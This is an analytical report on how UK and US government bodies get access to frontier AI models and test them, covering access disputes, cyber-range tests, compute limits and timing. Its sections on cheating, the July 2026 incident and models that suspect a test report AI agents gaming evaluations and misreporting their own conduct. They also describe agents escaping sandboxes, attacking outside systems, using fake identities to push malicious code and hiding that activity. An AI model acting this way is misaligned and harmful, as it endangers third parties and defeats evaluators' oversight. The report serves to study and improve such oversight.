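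AISI lost that privilege in September. Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1, saying in the launch announcement that the model was available only to some American organisations. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic had now declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month.

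The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on computer security. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior official told Politico that the developers were American companies and that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official also said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

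President Trump had objected more broadly, saying that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). The companies did not object to the request.

The security argument has some merit, because a model that is good at finding software flaws will find some in American hospitals and power stations, and the government may want time to fix them before anyone abroad can use the model. But AISI is an allied government's testing body and has close links to British intelligence, so letting it test a model is much less risky than releasing the model to foreign customers. The United States could also have fixed its systems while AISI ran its tests.

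Reviewing a model in two countries, one after the other, also takes more time. If American officials use the full 30 days and the company does not delay its launch, AISI may get only a few days with the model before release, or none. The policy also puts CAISI, the smaller testing body, first. The NSA and other agencies can add expertise, but they may not check for everything AISI would have.

Britain argued that AI developed in America could threaten British systems too. The heads of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ had reportedly warned ministers that hostile states and terrorists could use AI against sensitive infrastructure. Ministers also wanted tighter control of AI companies. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had promised at the United Nations to seek common safety standards during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was preparing a speech arguing that the companies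 could not be left to regulate themselves. These plans may have made Washington less willing to help, since Trump wanted American developers largely to police themselves.

Narayan lobbied the Trump administration behind the scenes, according to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026). On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request and that AISI would again get unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The administration had not explained why it withdrew the request, although it had given its reasons for making it.

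Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the request and the restoration of access, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI waited longer than that for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was already withholding the model when Politico's story appeared. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take its privileged access for granted.

A British law that made access a condition of selling a model there would give AISI more leverage, but it would not remove the American veto. A company given contradictory instructions by the two governments might simply launch late in Britain, a much smaller market than the United States. The dispute also matters to other allies. Germany decided in June 2026 to set up its own AI security institute, which will need models from the same few American companies. Two days after the reversal, Conner was still asking whether the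 unpublished framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

Testers usually get no early access to the strongest Chinese models. CAISI's five announced agreements are all with American companies, and it tests Chinese models after their developers publish them. The August framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release, according to Axios. Nolan points out that this excludes models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which are among those that worry Washington most. Some companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model.

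Once a model's weights are public, testers have better access to it, including its internals, than they usually get to a closed American model, but everyone else has the same access. The EU AI Act applies to the most capable open-weight models and to foreign companies that supply them in Europe, but a fine or a sales ban would not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

The lag between closed and open-weight models gives testers some warning. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it said the model was three to six months behind the leading ones. If that estimate is right, AISI and CAISI will already have seen similar abilities in American models and can have tests ready on release day. They can also warn banks and hospitals what to expect from the next open-weight release. This works only while Chinese developers remain behind, and testing American models reveals little about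 weaknesses specific to a Chinese model, such as a hidden backdoor.

### Models that companies keep for themselves

A company can use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it. Its employees might use the model to write code, run experiments or help train a successor. An internal model doesn't give the public a new way to cause harm, but it may have access to the company's computers and fewer safeguards than a public product.

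Security incidents can happen before a model is released. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its software had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's researchers later traced the incident, which involved an unreleased model, to early May, when AI agents that were struggling with security tasks began leaving one another notes in an internal software repository. The agents then shared partial attacks and divided up the work.

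Because the model was still unreleased in early August, a government review in the 30 days before its launch would have started in July at the earliest, about two months after the agents began leaving notes. Asking companies to submit nearly finished models widens this gap, because they may already have used those models for a long time. The August framework would limit employees' access during the review, but only after those months of internal use. A company that never planned to release a model to trusted partners would have no release date to count the 30 days back from.

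CAISI has tested models that are still unreleased, so its agreements can cover this period if companies cooperate. But governments generally depend on what companies tell them. A voluntary accord that six AI companies signed with Trump in late September relies on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 9 October, Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. These reports are useful, but they arrive only after something has gone wrong and the company has noticed.

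LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, wants mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate serious cases and more information about how companies use their models internally. Officials could get that information by requiring a review when a company first gives a powerful model to its staff or connects it to important systems. This would catch problems earlier, but officials would have to define "powerful" in a way that doesn't interrupt ordinary research, in which companies train many versions that they soon discard. Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company, could also watch how its staff use a model day to day.

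## How a government test of a frontier model is run

Besides getting access to a model, testers have to turn a general worry, such as that it might help criminals break into hospitals, into a measurement that a company or a minister can use. They do most of that work before the model arrives and after it has attempted the tests. AISI said in November 2024 that building its sets of tests had taken "thousands of hours". A computer can then run the tests on each new model with little supervision.

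### The steps of a test

A test of hacking ability goes roughly as follows.

1. Testers choose a threat and break it into parts. Someone attacking a hospital might have to find a way into its network, move between computers and take over the important ones. People who know how real attacks work have to decide which of these abilities matter most.
2. They build tasks that need those abilities and have answers a computer can check. They also time human experts on some of the tasks, to learn how hard they are.
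3. Engineers connect the model to tools. A language model only produces text, so they write a program, called a scaffold, that carries out the model's commands and sends back the results. The commands run in a sandbox, which AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* defines as an isolated environment for testing and monitoring a model.
4. The team sets a limit on test-time compute, the computing power the model may use on each attempt. Testers usually count it in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes.
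5. Computers run every task several times, since a model that fails once may succeed on the next attempt.
6. Testers read the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did. In AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a study of 6,390 of them, the institute found refusals and faulty tools as well as genuine failures. A score alone would have counted all of these as a lack of ability.
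7. Statisticians estimate how much the result might change if the team repeated the test with new attempts or similar tasks.
8. The team writes up the result, along with the computing limit and any other settings that affected it. Testing bodies from nine countries and the EU finished their first joint guidance on good practice in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

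Running the attempts takes little besides computing power, but the other steps need people. The hardest to find are those who can invent a realistic hacking task or tell from a transcript why a model failed. More computers therefore speed up a test only until transcripts arrive faster than staff can read them.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on AISI's cyber ranges

AISI began in 2023 by questioning chatbots about hacking and has since built much harder tests. It used two kinds on Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026. One was the capture-the-flag task, in which the model has to find a weakness in a small system and retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag". According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI averaged five attempts, each with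 a limit of 50 million tokens.

These tasks test one skill at a time, while a real attack may need dozens of steps in the right order. AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, called The Last Ones, represents a company's network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. The model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

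Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished it. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Star reported that AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a later version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports these results and notes that a later version of a model can change the estimate of its abilities even without a new release.

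Ten attempts are a small sample. A model that succeeds in three of them could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so the rise from three to six is weak evidence that the newer version was better. Its success on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence. The exact rate may hardly matter to a defender, because an attacker whose tool works three times in ten has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts.

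The ranges are also easier to attack than many real networks. The model starts with access to the network, no staff try to stop it, and it is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model's early failure on Cooling Tower was also hard to interpret. AISI built that range to test attacks on industrial equipment, but the model got stuck in the ordinary computer systems, so the result did not show whether it could attack the equipment.

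Sceptics have questioned how much the Mythos results matter. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* examines one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and yet its launch led to no catastrophe. This is a good reason not to predict a disaster from a test score, but a weaker objection to the tests themselves, because the public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards and many of its possible targets had better defences than AISI's ranges.

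### What the computing limit does to the result

Until late 2025, testers could set a fairly low computing limit without missing much, because most models soon got stuck. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this has changed. AISI and Irregular, a company that also tests models' hacking ability, each ran some of their private tasks with a much higher limit than usual, 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Both used software that condensed the model's earlier work so that it could keep going. Models from November 2025 improved with 10 to 50 times the usual allowance, while older ones gained less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using more than 10 million tokens.

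AISI's later study, *More compute, more capability*, extended the work to software, mathematics and health. It expresses some results as a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

| Test | Computing limit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks, models at the current frontier | Raised from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens | Time horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14 |
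| Hacking tasks, one recent frontier model | Raised from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens | Time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours |
| Public software tasks | Raised from 1 million to 10 million tokens | Performance rose by about 25% |
| Public mathematics and academic questions | Raised from 1 million to 5 million tokens | Performance rose by about 22% |
| The Last Ones | Below 30 million tokens | No model finished |
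| HealthBench, a health test | Usual limit | Every model had already stopped improving |

A low token limit distorts results most on long tasks. AISI found that a task that takes a person twice as long needs roughly 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A limit that is ample for a ten-minute puzzle may therefore stop a model halfway through a day-long task, which would be scored as a failure. More computing helps most when the model can check its own work, for example by running a program it has written. That may be why the health test showed no such gain.

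The token limit also affects estimates of how quickly models improve. Over the past year, the upward trend AISI measured in models' hacking ability was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models benefit more from extra computing. The time horizons are also uncertain, because AISI timed human experts on little more than a third of its hacking tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

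### What a sound test costs

At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of the 78 hacking tasks in AISI's later analysis would cost about $3,900, which any testing body can afford.

Costs rise quickly for harder tasks, because each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate in AISI's tests by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which is 25 times as many. If the pattern continued, gaining another 25 points would take 25 times as many again, or 1.25 billion tokens. At $60 per 50 million tokens, each attempt would cost $1,500. Testing one model for one kind of threat, with ten attempts at each of 50 such tasks, would cost $750,000. This is an eighth of the yearly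 computing budget in the Institute for Progress's plan for a full CAISI.

Testers also can't easily tell how much computing to allow in a test. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, so its score is only a minimum estimate of its ability. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) argues that some recent models keep improving when given far more computing than they used on any task in training, which makes tests for dangerous abilities much harder. Testers can no longer assume that a model's training limits how much computing it can use well.

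Irregular suggests calculating the "cost per success", which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If three of ten attempts succeed and each attempt costs $60, the cost per success is $200. This figure is high when the computing limit is very low, falls as the model gets enough time to finish, and rises again when extra computing only prolongs hopeless attempts. Testers can avoid wasting money by setting the limit where the cost per success is lowest. That limit is sensible for estimating what an ordinary criminal would pay, but a hostile government might be willing to spend far more for one success.

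### Why a human study in biology takes longer

In some biology tests, much as in the hacking tests, a model answers questions and experts or software grade its answers. AISI has found that models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. These tests produce results quickly, but they don't show whether a model would enable a beginner to do the lab work.

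To find out whether a model helps untrained people do laboratory work, researchers need a trial with people. They recruit volunteers with no laboratory training, get safety and ethics approval, and randomly give some of them the model while the others use only ordinary sources. Everyone then attempts the same harmless procedure. The study normally takes months, partly because it has to wait for cells to grow.

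Computing power does little to shorten biology tests with volunteers. Testers can reset a cyber range and start again at once, but a biology test needs new volunteers for each attempt, because anyone who has spent weeks on a procedure is no longer a beginner. The company may also have replaced the model by the time the results are ready. A testing body therefore often has to choose between a quick test of what a model knows about biology and a slow test of how much it helps beginners.

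### Models that cheat

A model can also get a high score by cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope to reach the goal by a shortcut. Without being prompted to cheat, models searched the internet for solutions, probed the testing software for the answer or attacked computers that were not part of the task.

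All the models in the analysis tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of attempts for Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. The rate for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol was 12.6%. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and thinks the way a company trains its model matters more.

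AISI uses a second AI model to look for cheating by reading the transcript of each attempt and flagging suspicious actions. Staff also review the transcripts by hand before publishing a result. AISI tested the monitoring model on known cases of cheating, but the model can still miss some, so the true rates of cheating may be higher than the reported ones. To the best of AISI's knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its published results, though no tester could be certain of that.

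Two easier methods of detecting cheating worked badly. When AISI asked models about their behaviour, their answers did not reliably disclose cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. The models' written reasoning often didn't mention cheating. In some cases the reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took the action anyway. Staff therefore have to check what the model did, which slows the test down. AISI notes that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a research non-profit.

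In one case, AISI accidentally set a task that was impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. It did no damage, but AISI acknowledges that the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

### The July 2026 incident

AISI published its cheating study on 21 July. Four days later, agents in another test took the first of the 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. The test compared an existing cyber range with a new one, and seven models made 122 attempts in all. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers had allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it.

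The actions took place during 10 of the attempts, between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten to Mythos 5, which therefore went beyond its task in about a fifth of its 43 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol made the tenth attempt.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. An agent also left public messages for others working on the same challenge. Later agents found the messages and reused its accounts.

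AISI discovered the problem on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the attempts within an hour. AISI's investigation found no real-world harm, but the institute admits that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Mistakes in some task prompts had led the agent to infer that it could succeed only by going outside the permitted scope. That is only a partial explanation, because in other attempts the agent had the instructions it needed and still went outside the scope. AISI had not specifically told the agent to leave real people alone, and had assumed that a model's training made this unnecessary. The institute had also accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough.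 The impossible task in its cheating study had been a fairly clear warning.

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. With support from the National Cyber Security Centre, it tightened control of internet access, introduced monitoring that can flag or block an action during the test, and began designing tests on the assumption that a model may go beyond its task. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated 1 October, AISI announced that it could resume most testing that week. The pause therefore covered 22 September, when Anthropic and OpenAI launched three new models. Even with access to those models, AISI probably could not have run its riskiest tests in time.

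These changes limit what a badly behaved model can do but don't make it behave better. AISI (2026) argues that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model acts as expected. The institute has also used the incident to build a test that simulates this kind of attack. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

### Models that suspect a test

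During the incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports the same reasoning in a recreation of the test with simulated people. The model's grounds for this belief were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

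Such reasoning gives developers the excuse that a model behaved badly only because it thought nobody would get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to treat the behaviour as important evidence of a fault. That seems right, because a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones would also be dangerous outside a test.

A model could also correctly recognise a test and then behave unusually well or hide an ability. Testers have difficulty concealing a test from a model. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox with almost no access to outside networks and told it to explore. The agent identified AISI from the network settings and security certificates. It also worked out the operator's full name and reconstructed a timeline of AISI's research.

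Testers can remove clues like these and make the task more realistic, but realistic tasks carry their own risks, as the July incident showed. They can also look for deliberate underperformance, known as "sandbagging". AISI has compared ten methods of detecting it.

### Getting the best out of a model

More often, a low score reflects poor elicitation, the testers' term for drawing out a model's best performance. After a joint exercise with other countries in July 2025, AISI repeated a warning from earlier exercises that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". It published a protocol for elicitation experiments the same month, which should at least help testers compare methods consistently.

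Better elicitation can make models harder to compare over time. To keep its long-term trend consistent, AISI gives every model a simple scaffold and only 2.5 million tokens per task, even though it knows this understates what recent models can do. Without that limit, recent models' success rates are too high for the method to estimate a time horizon. AISI therefore needs separate tests with higher limits and better tools to estimate how dangerous a model could be.

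The security changes after July may create a similar difficulty. A real attacker can download any tool from the internet, so an agent with restricted internet access may score lower than it would if an attacker were using it. Testers can supply the tools they expect the agent to need, but they may miss some.

### Tools that let a small team do more

Inspect, AISI's free testing software, saves engineers from building a new system for every test. It handles prompts, tools and long exchanges with a model, and can use another model to grade the answers. AISI also publishes dozens of ready-made tests for Inspect, and since June 2026 it has published more of the software behind its own evaluations. A new institute can start with these instead of hiring a large engineering team. The public tests are less useful for judging the newest models, since a company may have trained its model on the questions.

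Another tool, optstop, reduces the number of repeated attempts. Testers often run every task the same number of times, even when the first few results are enough to give an answer. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes how optstop recalculates the uncertainty as results come in and stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise or stable enough. In an evaluation of 200 tasks with ten attempts at each, it removed 57% to 97% of the planned attempts across nine trial settings and led to the same overall conclusions.

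The savings are impressive but will be smaller for some of the most important tests. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) notes that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. Optstop does not shorten individual attempts, and when a model gets only ten attempts at a cyber range, there are few repeats to cut. Optstop also deliberately stops later when a model almost always fails, because a single success could reveal a dangerous ability.

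Other tools help testers read transcripts faster. AISI's Inspect Scout searches transcripts for problems. In October 2026, AISI released Transect, which helps testers follow an agent's work and decide what to examine closely. It also lets them check their interpretation against the original record, which is useful when a summary might be wrong.

Anthropic has used AI to read transcripts on a far larger scale. After its own models broke into outside systems during tests, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. A person spending ten minutes on each flagged transcript would need about 900 working years to read them all. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an earlier AI search had overlooked a set of transcripts containing one of the four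 incidents. Staff found the set while preparing files for METR.

AISI's engineers have also used frontier models to look for configuration errors in the institute's research platform, as they described on 7 July 2026. AISI could not have relied on such a search to prevent the incident later that month, because the open internet access was deliberate. Someone still had to ask whether a setting that had been safe enough for last year's models was safe for Mythos 5.

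## Whether the tests finish in time

An accurate, cheap and safe test can still finish too late to be useful. Companies rarely announce when they gave a tester their model, so outsiders can't measure how long most testers had. The dates of a model's release and of a government's published findings are easier to find, and the gap between them shows roughly how long the public waits for those findings.

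### When the results came out

| Model and tester | Tester's access | First release | Result published | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (AISI and CAISI) | Before release, date unknown | 22 October 2024 | 19 November 2024 | 28 days |
| o1 (AISI and CAISI) | Before release, date unknown | 5 December 2024 | 18 December 2024 | 13 days |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (CAISI) | After release, date unknown | 21 August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 40 days |
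| Mythos Preview (AISI) | Before release, date unknown | 7 April 2026, to about 40 organisations | 13 April 2026 | 6 days |
| GPT-5.5 (AISI) | Before release, date unknown | April 2026 | Between 28 April and 5 May 2026 | Under 5 weeks |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI) | Unknown | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 30 days at most |
| Kimi K3 (AISI and CAISI) | Unknown | 16 July 2026; weights due by 27 July | 23 July 2026 | 7 days |
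| GPT-6 Astra (AISI) | Unknown | Unknown | 28 September 2026 (conduct); 1 December 2026 (hacking) | Unknown |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (AISI) | Tests ran 10–13 November 2026 | About 17 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 14 days |

In every case where the dates are known, the first users had the model before the government published its findings. But AISI and CAISI tested several of the American models before launch, so the developers could learn of a problem before everyone else.

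The 13-day wait for test results after o1's launch in 2024 did little harm, because the results contained no warning. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), now called CAISI and AISI, tested the model on biology, hacking and software development. In their summary, they judged it largely on par with the models they compared it with, apart from some extra ability in hacking problems that involved cryptography.

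GPT-6.2 Astra was much more dangerous, and the dates of its test are unusually clear. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI published the model's system card, its own account of the model's abilities and risks, on 17 November, so it had about four days between the end of the tests and the launch. That is long enough to tighten a filter or restrict who can use the model, but probably too short to retrain and retest it.

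The tests themselves take up much of a four-day window. A typical successful attack on AISI's hardest network took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and its predecessor 42.6 hours, so AISI could run the predecessor about twice in succession. AISI can run many attempts at once, but if staff then find a mistake in the setup, they may not have time to repeat them all.

System cards usually come out on launch day, so the public reads the developer's account first. Anthropic (2026) published its card for Mythos Preview on 7 April, six days before AISI's findings. On 8 April it corrected the card, partly to match the latest version of a report by Eleos AI Research, so at least one outside evaluator had apparently still been revising its work around the launch.

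Governments took longest to evaluate Chinese models. CAISI's September 2025 report also covered DeepSeek's R1, more than eight months after the model came out on 20 January and briefly shook American technology shares.

CAISI was much faster in 2026. It published its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro within a month of the model's release, and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) took a week. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, first offered the model through its own servers and planned to release the weights by 27 July, so the two governments could publish a warning before anyone could download it. They would not have that chance if a developer released the weights on the first day.

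How soon test results come out also depends on whether CAISI is allowed to publish them. In a June letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, although the Kimi K3 assessment came out the following month.

### How many models a team can test

Miami Herald's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight* (2026) also reports that CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026. That is about two a month since its first company agreements in August 2024. The centre now has roughly 30 staff. The count is only a rough guide to what they can do, because one evaluation may take weeks of work on a new model and another may be a quick rerun of old tests on an updated one.

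AISI has tested frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It has published results for at least 11 models released in 2026, from Claude Opus 4.6 in February to GPT-6.2 Astra in November, or slightly more than one a month. The true rate is higher because AISI also runs tests it does not publish.

It is hard to say what share of frontier releases this covers, because the total depends on whether a smaller or updated version counts as a new model and on how close to the frontier a model has to be. But releases do come in bunches. Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models on 22 September 2026.

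A simple sum shows why bunching matters. The assumptions are illustrative:

- A testing body of 30 people has 20 testers, who each work 44 weeks a year.
- They spend half their time building new tests and writing reports, which leaves 440 person-weeks a year for testing models.
- A full evaluation takes six people three weeks, or 18 person-weeks.

The team can complete 24 evaluations a year, which is about CAISI's actual rate. If new models arrived evenly, the team could keep up with two a month.

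If three developers each gave the team a model three weeks before launching on the same day, the three evaluations would need 18 testers, but only 10 are free if the others continue building tests. The team could manage all three by stopping its other work, but a fourth model would have to wait. If the developers gave one week's notice, a single evaluation would occupy 18 of the 20 testers. That assumes the team can divide the work among 18 people, which is doubtful when staff have to read the first transcripts before they can correct the setup and try again.

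A body that can handle the yearly number of models may therefore still miss the launches that matter most. It can get through a busy month by postponing work on new tests, but then its old tests become too easy sooner. Hiring more people would help with both problems. Longer notice from developers would also help, and it would cost the government nothing.

### How quickly a result goes out of date

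Delay matters more when models improve quickly. AISI tracks the length of hacking tasks that frontier models can complete 80% of the time, known as their time horizon. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, based on progress since late 2024, when models that write out their reasoning first appeared.

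A short formula turns the doubling time into the cost of a delay:

growth = 2^(*L*/*d*)

In the formula 2^(*L*/*d*), *L* is the delay in months from the release of the tested model to the day someone uses the result, and *d* is the number of months it takes for the length of tasks the newest models can complete to double. The formula gives how many times as long those tasks are by the end of the delay. If *d* is roughly four months, a delay of one month gives 2^(1/4), or about 1.19, so the newest models can complete tasks 19% longer than the tested model could. A delay of seven months gives 2^(7/4), so they can complete tasks about 3.4 times as long.

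| Doubling time | One-month delay | Four-month delay | Seven-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (round figure) | 19% longer | 2.0 times as long | 3.4 times as long |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 16% longer | 1.8 times as long | 2.8 times as long |
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 9% longer | 1.4 times as long | 1.8 times as long |

If a report describes a frontier model that can complete 16-minute tasks, the length AISI measured for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a ministry acts on it seven months later, the best models will by then complete tasks of about 45 minutes, assuming task length keeps doubling every 4.7 months, as in AISI's trend.

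Most of the recent publication delays look small by this measure. AISI's six-day delay with Mythos Preview corresponds to growth of 3%, and its 14-day delay with GPT-6.2 Astra to 7%. CAISI's 40-day delay with DeepSeek V3.1 corresponds to 21%. Publishing another week sooner would gain little compared with what a ministry loses if it takes half a year to respond.

Other researchers have found similar rates. AISI calculates from METR's data that the length of software tasks models can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested models and ten security professionals on hacking tasks and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Measured from 2019, the doubling time was 9.8 months. The three groups use much the same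 method, so a flaw in it could affect all their results, but they tested different tasks and all found doubling times measured in months.

AISI cautions that its 4.7-month estimate rests on few models, although leaving out any one of them keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a low computing limit, and GPT-5.5 did the same with five of them. Both models substantially beat the trend, but it is unclear by how much, because AISI did not have longer tasks on which they might have failed.

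The formula also smooths out progress that comes in jumps. Mythos Preview was a large advance, while its successor, Mythos 5, improved only modestly on hacking tests, according to Epoch AI. A month's delay can therefore make almost no difference or miss a large advance. A model that can complete tasks twice as long is also not necessarily twice as dangerous. Being able to complete a whole break-in rather than just the first half may matter a great deal, but a further doubling might make little difference to a small company that any of the newest models could already attack. The trend can't be used to estimate how fast models are improving in biology.

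### A test that models solved on its first use

AISI had seen that its hacking tests were becoming too easy and had started on harder ones. The hardest, a cyber range called Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The security firm SpecterOps helped, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, as Constantin reports.

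In earlier ranges, AISI deliberately left a weak route for the model to find. Zero Energy has no planted route, according to AISI's technical report on the results, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A model has to find a way through a network that its builders have tried to secure.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and an unrelated fault cut short the twelfth. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. AISI had removed the models' safeguards against hacking, so its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not show what the public versions would do. Henry de Zoete of AISI wrote on X, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

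The two successful models also worked in a way AISI had not seen on its ranges before. They formed ideas about how the network might fail, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. A test designer can list and block known methods of attack, but preparing for a method the model invents during the test is much harder.

A configuration mistake made the network easier to attack than AISI had intended. The models started with more access to internal systems than they should have had, although they had no passwords. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they effectively began with a foothold in the network. Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks, and no security staff were watching it. The next version will separately test starting from outside and starting from a foothold. The mistake cannot explain the whole result, because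 GPT-5.6 Sol failed under the same conditions, but it is still unclear whether the Astra models could have broken in without the extra access.

Zero Energy still separates weak models from strong ones, and it can still be used to compare the two strong models on speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful attack cost $168, against $429 for GPT-6 Astra. But the range can no longer measure how much further a model could go. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". If a future model also succeeds 12 times out of 12, a minister will not be able to tell from its score on the range whether it is slightly or vastly more dangerous than GPT-6.2 Astra.

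People took five months to build one test range, and a model beat it in about five hours. As Thesis9 points out, these two times, which some news coverage emphasized, compare building a test with passing it, not human attackers with AI ones. The build time matters for planning because, on AISI's trend, the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. A range that is just beyond the best model when work begins will probably be within reach of a newer one when it opens.

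A designer can also use the formula to work out how hard to make a range. If a range takes five months to build and should stay difficult for a year after that, it has to be too hard for models that appear 17 months after work begins. Those models would complete tasks about four times as long as today's models can if the doubling time is eight months, and about 12 times as long if it is 4.7 months. In AISI's study of computing limits, frontier models with a generous limit could already complete tasks of about 14 hours. Twelve times that is nearly 170 hours, or more than four weeks of an expert's working time. To learn how hard such a task is, AISI would need several experts to spend a month each on it, which would delay the range further.

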